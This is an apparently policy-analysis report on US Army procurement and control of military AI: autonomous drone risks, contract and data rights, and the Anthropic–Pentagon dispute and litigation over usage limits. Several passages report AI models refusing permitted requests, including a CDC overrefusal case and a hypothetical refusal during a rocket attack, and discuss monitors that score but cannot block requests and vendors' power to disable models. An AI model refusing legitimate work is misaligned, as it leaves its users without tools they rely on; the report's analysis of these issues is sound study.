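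Gen. Dagvin Anderson, who heads US Africa Command, called the idea of AI taking over lethal responsibilities "ghoulish", but told CBS News that it would be foolish not to adopt the technology because adversaries will. How urgent that is depends on how far those adversaries have got. Bondar and Mande are inconsistent about this, writing first that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself, with Russia's V2U the closest, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* reports that Bondar told a webinar the technology still fell short of its promise, which fits the first statement better. Target recognition and help with navigation, however, are already routine in Ukraine. The United States therefore has good reason to hurry with those two, but less reason to rush to automate the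 decision to fire.

### The case against

Misidentification can be a serious problem even with good software, because most objects in a landscape aren't targets. Suppose a drone's software recognises 98 per cent of enemy tanks and mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. A commander sends a swarm to search a district containing 10 tanks and 490 trucks, tractors and buses. The software will correctly label about 10 tanks, but will also label about 10 of the other vehicles as tanks. If the drones attack everything labelled as a tank, about half of the vehicles they attack will be trucks, tractors or buses.

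The same software would do far better against a column of tanks and five supply trucks in open desert. It would still find about 10 tanks, and would have about a 10 per cent chance of mislabelling even one truck. An accuracy figure from a test range means little until somebody specifies where the drones will search. A commander who draws a tight search area exercises real control over who gets killed, even if nobody approves the individual strikes.

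These percentages are invented, and human pilots make mistakes too. But in 2003, automatic fire from Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft and killed aircrew.

Software can also repeat one error across many weapons. A pilot who mistakes a bus for a tank makes one mistake and may see the result, but a thousand drones running the same software can all make that mistake in the same hour, until someone notices and orders them to stop. If jamming has cut the link, the order won't arrive. Jamming is also the strongest reason to make an attack drone autonomous, so the drones are most useful when there is no human on the loop. The only limits left are those that people set before launch, such as the search area, the time allowed and the list of targets. Nobody has yet fielded such swarms, so there is no battlefield record of a failure on this scale. But the risk follows from running the same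 software on every drone, and the Army would be unwise to wait for an example.

The worry that robots will make war easier to start is the hardest to test. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. Bondar and Mande use this as a reason to send robots instead, which would clearly be safer for crews and rescuers. But a president deciding whether to order a raid also has to consider that it might require such a rescue, and using uncrewed aircraft would remove that concern.

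Justin Logan of the Cato Institute sees a related danger in the Senate's proposed robot command. In Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*, he predicts that it would act as "a sales team" for autonomous systems, much as regional commands press for more attention to their regions. Both worries are predictions, and neither justifies sending a soldier to clear a minefield when a robot could do it. They do matter for attack drones, because sending a drone leaves no family waiting for a soldier to come home. The decision to send one should therefore stay with a commander senior enough to answer for the whole raid.

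## How contracts shape what gets built

A commander who sends out attack drones relies on software that a company wrote. If the drones start mistaking buses for tanks, the Army has to find the cause, correct the software and send the correction to every unit. The contract determines whether the Army can do any of that without the company, and officials may have signed it years before anyone noticed a problem.

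### Four ways to buy

The Army buys AI in four main ways, which usually give it different amounts of power over the software.

| How the Army buys | What it pays for | What it can usually inspect and change |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional programme | A company develops something to the Army's requirements | A lot, if public money paid for the development and the contract makes the company hand over the code |
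| Prototype agreement | A company builds a trial version, on terms that the two sides negotiate largely from scratch | Whatever the Army negotiated |
| Commercial licence | Use of a product that the company also offers to other customers | Settings and the Army's own data, but rarely the code |
| Enterprise agreement | Many separate orders from one company, at prices and on terms agreed once | Whatever the main agreement and each order provide |

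In a traditional programme, the Army can normally read the code, change it and pass it to another company if public money paid for all the development. On large contracts without enough competition, the company also has to certify its costs, so that both sides negotiate from the same figures. Certification takes time, and critics say the paperwork discourages new suppliers.

In 1989 Congress created prototype agreements, which officials call "other transactions", to bring in universities and others that rarely worked for the military. These agreements are exempt from many of the ordinary rules on competition and pricing. Pentagon spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures that Toh and Ayoub cite. Most of the money has gone to the big traditional weapons makers.

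Commercial buying has also spread well beyond office software. Legally, a product is commercial if it is "of a type" the public uses, even if a company developed it mainly for the military. The Pentagon has bought Maven licences on that basis. Hegseth has told software buyers to use by default either prototype agreements or a fast procedure that treats everything as commercial.

### Two agreements worth up to $30 billion

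On 31 July 2025 the Army merged 75 contracts involving Palantir's products into one enterprise agreement lasting up to ten years. The Army and other Pentagon agencies can buy up to $10 billion under the agreement, but they have not committed to spending that much (U.S. Army, 2025).

Anduril's agreement followed on 13 March 2026. It replaced more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements and covers hardware as well as software, according to the U.S. Army (2026). It runs for five years, the Army can extend it for five more, and the total can reach $20 billion.

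A ceiling of this kind sets the most the Army can spend without committing it to spend anything. "There's no money attached to it," Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order* (2026). The known orders are much smaller than the ceilings. By Toh and Ayoub's count, published in March 2026, the Army had committed $71 million under Palantir's agreement, or 0.7 per cent of the cap. Anduril's agreement began with an $87 million order for counter-drone software. A later $65 million order for TITAN hardware brought its total to $152 million, or 0.8 per cent of the cap.

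Those totals are probably too low. In June the Army used the same agreement to choose Anduril's data layer for its new command system, NGC2, but did not give Breaking Defense a price. Anduril's October contract to install that layer is worth up to $1.8 billion. *Anduril Lands Up to $1.8B Army NGC2 Fielding Contract* (McMiler, 2026) puts the contract's first period at $162.8 million and lists the contract separately from the enterprise agreement. Even if that first period counted towards the $20 billion, known orders would total about $315 million, or 1.6 per cent of that amount.

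A high maximum contract value doesn't guarantee that the product will work. In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. By 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and most of the soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. Anduril took over as lead contractor in 2025.

The ceiling still affects what the Army buys next, because ordering from an existing agreement is much easier than starting a new contract. The Army says this won't reduce competition. *Smarter Acquisition* (Lynch, 2026), an article for the Army's contracting command, explains that rivals can still compete for orders beyond the work the Army originally merged, although a buyer can get approval to go to a single company. For the merged work itself, the Pentagon's notice of the Palantir deal, reproduced in EnvZone's *$10B Contract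 Transitions Palantir’s Existing Work Under Unified Army Agreement* (2025), records one bid. Other companies could not easily have bid to take over Palantir's existing contracts, so the single bid doesn't suggest anything improper, but it left the Army with no rival offer to compare with Palantir's price.

Every order under Anduril's agreement has a fixed price, so the company pays for overruns and keeps any savings. Steckman says the aim is to take risk "out of the government's hands". Mathews (2026) warns in *A turning point at the Pentagon* that fixed prices have worked badly for immature designs. Boeing lost more than $7 billion on a tanker aircraft. Anduril is much smaller, so a bad order could hurt both its finances and the units that depend on it.

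A fixed price also gives a company a reason to do only what the order specifies. If the order doesn't mention a log of target nominations, or a camera picture beside each label, a company that adds them pays for them out of its own profit. The Army therefore has to specify the features that make human control possible in the order before it agrees the price.

### TITAN, from ten prototypes to eight trucks

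TITAN, the truck that searches sensor data for targets, began as a contest between Palantir and Raytheon, now part of RTX. According to the U.S. Army, each company was to build a prototype of the larger version, based partly on feedback from soldiers. The Army chose Palantir in March 2024. Nesaw (2024), in *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype*, puts the prototype agreement at $178.4 million for five large and five small vehicles, or about $17.8 million each, including the work of adding new technology.

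The 2026 production order cost $192 million for eight trucks, or $24 million each, about a third more than before. One would normally expect the price to fall, because the companies have already done much of the design work. The mix of sizes doesn't explain the rise, since half of the trucks were large both times. Inflation, better equipment or a longer period of support might explain some of it. But the published figures break down the spending only by company, so an outsider can't tell what the extra $6 million per truck pays for.

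Palantir leads the team and gets $127 million of the order, according to Lawrence. L3Harris, Sierra Nevada Corporation, Strategic Technology Consulting and World Wide Technology work alongside it. Anduril gets $65 million for the hardware and its shelters, which it builds in Costa Mesa, California. Soldier Systems' *Anduril to Deliver Hardware and Shelter Integration for Army's TITAN Program* reports that the Army ordered this part through Anduril's enterprise agreement. Paying Anduril directly avoids a mark-up by Palantir, but if the hardware and software fail to work together, the Army has to deal with two companies under separate orders.

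Palantir also leads the software development, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Palantir to Build Prototypes for Army’s First AI-Defined Targeting Station*, but it doesn't necessarily own all the code. *The Right Balance* (Weissert, 2025), an Army article on intellectual property, lists commercial, open-source, custom-built and government-owned components in the prototypes. The Army's rights can differ by component, so the question is who controls the one that labels targets.

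TITAN's vehicle is easier to replace than its software. The Army has already put the system on three kinds of vehicle, including a light infantry vehicle, after soldiers asked for more choice. Palantir's Akash Jain described the approach to Axios as "bending the metal around the software". The Army is keeping nine of the prototypes in use, according to OODA Loop, so it will have at least 17 trucks when the new ones arrive, and it expects to order more in fiscal 2027. Changing the software supplier becomes more expensive with each truck the Army adds and each analyst it trains to use TITAN.

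The wording of contract requirements will also matter. Maj. Dell Barnes, a product manager for TITAN, said that a human would always be "on the loop", and also that an analyst would always approve a target before it went to the artillery. Having an analyst approve every target would normally count as having a human "in the loop". If a contract asked only for a human on the loop, a company could satisfy it with software that forwards every target nomination unless an analyst stops it in time.

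### Who may read, retrain, export and replace

"Data rights" is shorthand for what the government may do with a company's software and technical documents. If analysts discovered that TITAN had started labelling logging trucks as rocket launchers, the Army would need several of these rights to deal with the problem on its own.

The Army would first want to read the code and the company's test results to find out when the mistakes began. The contract has to give it permission to do so and also require the company to deliver the files. Weissert defines the right to use something separately from the duty to deliver it. If the Army obtained only the right, it could have permission to read code it didn't have.

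To retrain the model, engineers would need its weights (the numbers set during training), suitable training images and permission to modify it. The Army's definition of computer software covers source code and algorithms, but it excludes databases and doesn't mention weights. A careful contract would name the weights and the training data. Without them, the Army can report the fault and wait for the company to fix it. The fix may come quickly in peacetime, but having to wait is a serious weakness if an enemy has just changed its camouflage.

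The Army's ability to export data can decide whether a competitor has any chance. Suppose TITAN's analysts have corrected 50,000 labels, at a minute each. That is more than 800 hours of expert work, and another company would need those corrections to train a better model. If the Army can't export them in a usable form, the competitor has to start without them.

Bringing in that competitor also requires connections that other companies can use. The Pentagon requires a modular design, which lets the Army swap components, and regards this as the main protection against vendor lock-in. The supplier keeps its code private and publishes only the connection. NorthStar, an Army navigation project, is meant to go further by having the government own the central design, so that new suppliers can join without negotiating over intellectual property.

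NGC2 is instead built around a company's product. The nine companies building its applications are sharing $93.6 million, according to Ceder. They can compete with one another, but they all depend on the data layer that Anduril leads. Anduril says the design is open and that the Army can add other firms' sensors, weapons and applications without rebuilding it. That may well be true, but the data layer would still be much harder to replace than any of the nine applications.

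Buying every right from every supplier would be wasteful. Companies charge for rights, or refuse to sell them, and the Army has no use for the source code of a map viewer. According to Weissert, the Army wants to avoid paying for intellectual property it doesn't need and paying repeatedly for work it has already funded. For software that labels or ranks targets, the Army should at least have the right to run independent tests, see the results of the company's own tests, and export the logs and the analysts' corrections. The right to retrain the software is worth paying for where conditions change quickly.

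The Army chose TITAN for a congressional pilot programme on the data needed to operate, maintain and install a system and to train its users. Such data would help soldiers repair a truck without calling the company, but it doesn't include permission to retrain the model. The Army says it has worked to define the "appropriate" rights for TITAN, but the word is vague here, as it is in Directive 3000.09, and leaves most of those rights unspecified.

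### The "right to integrate"

Operation Jailbreak, the event at Fort Carson in May 2026, was the Army's first attempt to use its new "right to integrate" policy. Leaders of ten companies announced it with Dan Driscoll, then the Army secretary, in the U.S. Army's *Army and defense sector announce, 'Right to Integrate' hackathon sprint* (2026). The Army wanted to fix an old problem in some command posts, where soldiers were copying information between eight or nine screens because the systems behind them couldn't exchange it.

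The Army asked companies to send engineers instead of salespeople, and to publish the interfaces that let other software connect to their products. By the end of May, about 600 people from more than 50 companies had taken part in the hackathon and opened up 74 military capabilities, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* (2026). A new online marketplace holds the documentation, which replaces manuals of up to 700 pages.

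Less had reached soldiers by 28 May, when the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said it had sent "a couple of patches" to forces in the Middle East, according to MeriTalk's *Army Pushes First ‘Jailbroken’ Defense Systems to CENTCOM*. *From the Army Acquisition Executive*, written in July by the Army's chief buyer, Brent Ingraham, gives the latest count of 60 systems that can now exchange data and more than 80 companies. These are the Army's own figures. A connection that works at Fort Carson must also work under jamming, so the Army planned further testing in its laboratories.

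Despite its name, the initiative did not create a legal right. Companies came voluntarily and at their own expense. "There's no stick, it was all carrot," Miller told DefenseScoop (*Operation Jailbreak*, 2026), although he had warned that companies that kept their interfaces closed could not join. The Army did not answer DefenseScoop's question about how it would deal with companies that refused to cooperate. Ingraham's promise to put documented interfaces into future contracts is more important than the event, because a company can abandon a voluntary arrangement once it has won the contract.

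The policy also does not let the Army look inside vendors' systems. "We don't want your intellectual property," Miller said, according to Federal News Network's *Army asks its vendors to ‘jailbreak’ their own systems* (2026). That arrangement is sensible for connecting a radar to a gun, and it probably explains why so many companies turned up. It could also help with human control, since the Army could connect a second company's recognition software and alert the analyst whenever the two programs label an object differently. But an open interface shows only what a program sends out, so it would pass on labels, right or wrong, without the reasons for them.

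Easy connections can also create weapons that nobody has reviewed. Ingraham writes that four companies used shared command software to join a ground robot to a weapon system within three days, and that no requirements document would have produced that result. He is probably right, and such a combination does no harm in an experiment. Before a unit took it to war, however, somebody would have to work out whether the robot, weapon and software together could select and engage targets. The Army should make that check part of approving a new connection.

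### How companies influence requirements

Soldiers have more say in these projects than they usually had when the Army wrote a requirement and waited years for delivery. TITAN's managers credit four years of feedback from units that used the prototypes. Anduril's engineers worked with soldiers during the NGC2 exercises, and the Army drew on ten months of feedback from two divisions when it chose the data layer. The Army says the lead companies also work with units to tailor applications and algorithms to each commander's priorities.

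This produces better software, particularly for people using it in the cold or at night. It also means the company helps to define the need it is paid to meet. A division that has practised for a year with one company's tools will tend to describe what it wants in terms of those tools. Soldiers also notice a slow screen at once, but they may never learn that the software missed a launcher. Anduril says NGC2 cut the time for artillery fires by 90 per cent in an exercise. If companies compete on figures like that, the Army has to ask for the error rate as well, because nobody in the exercise is likely to demand it.

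In 2025 the Army also created Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit, and commissioned four executives into it as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir and executives from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. They advise on AI strategy and on how soldiers could use the technology. They have built large systems, and the Army badly needs that experience to judge contractors' sales claims.

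The Army says the four will have no role in its contracts with private companies. Toh and Ayoub reply that the executives' advice could still increase demand for their companies' products. An executive who persuaded the Army that every division needed a single data platform would help any company that sells one, without discussing a contract. Publishing the unclassified advice would let competitors and Congress challenge it.

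Contractors' staff also move into government permanently. Michael Obadal, a senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025, responsible for its business operations and acquisition strategy. He promised to stay out of most matters affecting Anduril's finances and to give up his remaining shares. These promises deal with the most direct conflict of interest, but an official may still believe that his former employer's way of working is best, and the Army may have hired Obadal partly for that belief.

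Lobbying is the most familiar channel of influence, and the older companies still spend more on it. Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million in 2025 and RTX $10.6 million, against $4.4 million for Palantir and $1.7 million for Anduril. Relative to defence revenue, however, Palantir spent more than Lockheed, at about $4.90 for every $1,000 earned against about 15 cents. This comparison is rough because Palantir also lobbies for its other business. Since 2020, Palantir's lobbying spending has doubled and Anduril's has tripled.

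### What the Army gets for its speed

Ingraham argues for fast buying with an example from the war with Iran. The Army signed contracts for 13,000 counter-drone interceptors within ten days of the start of the operation, and equipment was reaching the region by the twentieth day. The Army had never bought these systems before. He argues that extra reviews and specifications often moved the risk from the buyers to the soldiers, who had to fight with old equipment while they waited. He writes that "delay is not neutral," which is plainly true for troops under drone attack.

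The Army also expects to save money by merging 118 contracts into its first 14 enterprise agreements. It estimates that these could save up to $5.3 billion over their lifetime through bulk discounts and by cutting out resellers' fees. Some saving is likely because different Army offices had been buying the same products at different prices. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, called the Palantir deal "one of many" to come, according to Nextgov's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025).

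Companies add that the Army can't build such software by itself, and that it should reward companies that can. Steven Simoni, who co-founded the firm that makes the Bullfrog turret, thinks the old system favoured "presentations, prototypes, and promises". Ingraham says the Army has dealt with more than 1,000 companies since autumn 2025, and that over half had never worked with it before. He doesn't say how many won contracts.

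Toh and Ayoub doubt that the savings will last. When the Army buys something as commercial, it gives up certified cost figures and relies on the market to keep the price down. But few other customers want software that handles secret data and selects targets, so the Army has few market prices to compare. They point to Honeywell, which doubled the price of a helicopter engine after the Pentagon classified it as commercial. They propose requiring certified costs on contracts above $750,000, instead of the present $10 million. That would catch overcharging, but such a low threshold would also burden the small companies they want to compete with Palantir.

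Their criticism of secrecy matters more for human control. They argue that when a company keeps the rights to essential parts of a system, the military may be unable to test or secure it properly. They cite an older programme, the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon left its maintenance to Lockheed Martin early on, and has struggled ever since to oversee repairs and control their cost. They see evidence of the same danger in Gabriele Chiulli's security memo about NGC2.

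Six months after writing that memo, Chiulli praised enterprise contracts in the Army's announcement of the Anduril agreement as a way to speed up the delivery of critical tools. This praise is consistent with the memo. The interceptors arrived quickly because the Army had cut the number of people who had to approve the purchase, and it could have done that while still requiring logs and independent tests.

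An enterprise agreement could make such terms easier to get. The Army negotiates once, so a clause giving it the right to test target-recognition software, export its records and see every change to the model could apply to all later orders. If the main agreement lacks the clause, each programme office has to ask for it separately, usually when it is in a hurry. The Army will have the most bargaining power over Anduril before March 2031, when it has to decide whether to extend the agreement for another five years. Until then, it can refuse to place any order for targeting software if the order lacks the clause.

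## Who sets the limits on use, the company or the government

The Army usually wants contract clauses that give it more access to a company's software. The best-known dispute in military AI, however, was over a clause that Anthropic wanted, which would have ruled out two military uses of its Claude models. The Pentagon would not accept it.

### How a model reaches a soldier

Soldiers rarely deal with the company that made the AI model they use. That company trains the model and delivers a copy to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. A cloud provider supplies the computers that run it, and an integrator such as Palantir connects it to the data and the screens. A soldier using Maven may not know which company's model generated the summary on the display.

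The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public account of this chain, because both sides had to give the judge evidence. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it. Once a model is running, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what users ask it. To update it, Anthropic has to supply a whole new model.

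Limits on use can enter at four points.

| Where the limit sits | How it works | Claude Gov before the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The maker teaches the model to decline some requests | Anthropic trained the model, so it could build in refusals |
| Technical filter | Separate software checks requests and may block them | A monitor scored requests for risk but could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores |
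| Usage policy | The customer agrees not to use the model for listed purposes | The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |
| Contract clause | Buyer and seller agree what the buyer may do | The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses", which would have removed the two remaining bans |

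When a model is trained to refuse a request, the refusal stops a soldier's work immediately. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of their requests, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. A usage policy, by contrast, is a contractual limit and does not itself block requests. If an officer had used Claude Gov to run an autonomous weapon, the model might have complied, and Anthropic would probably not have found out. The two limits at the centre of the dispute were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

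### From negotiation to blacklist

For most of 2025, the Pentagon made no recorded security complaint about these limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all the restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

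Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for limiting Claude's use in autonomous warfare and in surveillance. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came "from our understanding of how these particular models behave", and offered to help it move to another supplier.

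In an AI strategy memo dated 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order appears in a section subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a vendor's summary of the memo, lists a deadline of 180 days, which fell on 8 July.

Relations then worsened over a military operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software supplier. Press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the partisan site RedState. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object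 to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of Pentagon work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they treat Claude as both dangerous and indispensable.

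Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. His formal decisions of 3 March were narrower, excluding Anthropic from Pentagon systems under two laws. On 4 March Michael, who had just called the company an unacceptable threat in a memo, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all its systems within 180 days, by 1 September.

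### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because each law sends challenges to a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, which froze one designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation made under the other law, so that one stayed in force. The court was reluctant to manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

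Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk, which the law defines as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her order struck down the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to end its own contracts with the company and buy elsewhere.

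The government's account of the danger had also changed during her case. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk from future updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the law in that case, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse tasks manipulates it, whatever the motive. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying it had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson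 argued that the words around "manipulate" limit it to subversive or deceptive acts. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it doesn't ban Claude across the government.

The rulings are compatible on the meaning of "supply-chain risk" because the laws are worded differently, but they are harder to reconcile on why the government acted. The majority, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, and acted only when the company rejected the clause. This is good evidence that the contract set off the dispute. Lin has better evidence on the scale of the response.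 Forbidding a boot supplier to use Claude in its accounts department does not protect any weapon, and the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

The appeals court's reading could also apply to many companies besides Anthropic. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Almost any software company can update its product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the government could use the same logic against a firm that cuts off customers for not paying. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors.

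Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and the exclusion stands until a court rules otherwise. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

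### What "any lawful use" allows

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which reportedly included a "safety layer", within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In an internal message that later leaked, Amodei called this "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor on the day of his own company's break with the Pentagon. Hegseth had told him that other suppliers never raised concerns like Anthropic's. But a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Former secretaries of the armed services also filed in support of the company.

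A safety layer that blocks requests would affect what a soldier sees on the screen, but one that only records scores, like the monitor in Claude Gov, would at most help an investigator afterwards. Hegseth's memo puts the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, so OpenAI, Google and xAI face the same demand in new agreements, regardless of their ordinary usage policies.

The word "lawful" does little to limit autonomous weapons, because no American law in force bans them and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09. A company that accepts the clause therefore relies on the Pentagon's internal rules for human control. If it wants a stronger guarantee, it has to write one into the contract, as Anthropic tried to do.

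The Pentagon replied that it had no wish to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a radio station. But a ban on illegal surveillance might not stop an agency from using a model to combine separate travel, purchase and phone records that it lawfully holds on millions of people. The agency might learn little from those records until they were combined.

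Anthropic's limit on weapons would not have affected most of the Army's current work. An analyst could use Claude to summarise reports about a rocket launcher, and Maven could use it to help prepare a target for a commander's approval, because people would still decide on the strike. The limit would apply if the Army used Claude to choose human targets and fire without anyone's approval. It is less clear whether the limit would cover an anti-drone gun that fires by itself at uncrewed aircraft, since the gun is autonomous but normally kills nobody. Both sides would have needed a more exact definition than "lethal autonomous warfare" to settle such a case.

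### The contract rules in NSPM-11

In June, while both lawsuits were pending, President Trump turned part of the Pentagon's position into a rule for all national security agencies. In a memorandum, NSPM-11, he directed them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

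The White House memorandum requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes subcontractors, which matters because soldiers often get a model through another company's product. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for an operational need or for testing, but must report each one in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress or specify whether an agency may renew an exception.

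These rules deal with kill switches more clearly than with usage policies. On the evidence before Judge Lin, Claude Gov already met the kill-switch test, because Anthropic could not access a model once it was running. A model that the Army used through the company's own servers might fail it. In its introduction to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz, the Council on Foreign Relations describes the memorandum as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use, but the memorandum's text is less direct. A written ban on some uses does not give a company the technical power to block them, although the government could argue that a threat to sue would have the same effect.

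Trained refusals are also hard to classify. If the Pentagon knows about a refusal and approves the model anyway, the company has arguably disabled nothing. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning suggests otherwise, because the court treats the training itself as manipulation. The Army could avoid the argument by requiring each supplier to list the military tasks its model may decline, and then testing the model against the list.

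### Who should decide

The government's case begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and a president can dismiss a defence secretary, but neither voters nor soldiers can remove the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues that officials who answer to the public should make decisions about war. The institute adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm.

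For example, staff in an Army headquarters might be using a model to sort reports during a rocket attack when it refuses to continue because the request resembles something its maker has forbidden. They would then lose a tool they had planned to rely on at that moment. By Michael's account, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits, but this would be unworkable in an artillery battle. A large system may also contain several companies' models, and a sergeant can't be expected to remember a different set of permitted uses for each.

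Anthropic's best argument is that it knows where its models fail. A model that summarises documents well may still misidentify people or pursue a goal its user didn't intend, and the company has seen failures that a buyer may not have. The D.C. Circuit also took this danger seriously. Judge Katsas described the prospect of models "hallucinating inappropriate targets for lethal military force" as deeply sobering, alongside that of a model shutting down during an operation. He concluded that the president and the defence secretary must balance these two risks.

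A company that knows of a fault in its product has a strong reason to warn the buyer, but less reason to keep control over the buyer's decisions. The maker of a crane states its maximum load, and an officer may still decide to exceed it in an emergency and answer for the result. The Pentagon already evaluates each new model and can test claims about reliability itself. If Anthropic's tests showed that Claude often picked the wrong target, the Army would have good reason to accept the limit, whoever had proposed it, until a better model arrived.

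A company's right not to sell is a separate matter. Both sides accepted during the talks that the Pentagon could use another supplier. A company that refuses to sell gives up the revenue but does not reduce the government's authority. The government's case would be stronger if only one or two companies could make a good enough model, because they could then limit what the military could do by refusing to sell. At present several companies compete for the work, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to bring in models from more of them.

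Anthropic's other limit, on surveillance, is harder to justify as engineering advice because it rests on a judgement about privacy and gaps in the law, on which a company has no special authority. The Pentagon also has an obvious interest in the answer, so the surveillance limit is the best argument for letting Congress decide.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible-AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues in his half of the Council on Foreign Relations paper that Congress should write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised rules for autonomous weapons into law. Michael Horowitz, who wrote the other half, finds that policy has changed less since the Biden administration than the rhetoric suggests, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. He also asks how the country gains by depriving itself of one of the leading AI companies.

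If Congress banned a use of AI, Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause would exclude it from every contract containing the clause, without a company having to ask. The ban would also bind all suppliers equally, so none could win an order by allowing more uses. But statutes take years, as the unfinished Senate bill shows, and Congress can't update one each time a new model appears. Congress would do better to set the limits on surveillance and the minimum human role in the use of force, and leave testers to judge how reliable particular models are.

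### What changed for Army users

Claude was still running in Maven in May 2026, according to press reports, more than two months after Trump's order. The phase-out period allowed this until late summer. Meanwhile, the government's approach was inconsistent. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in the spring, and officials discussed further cooperation with the company.

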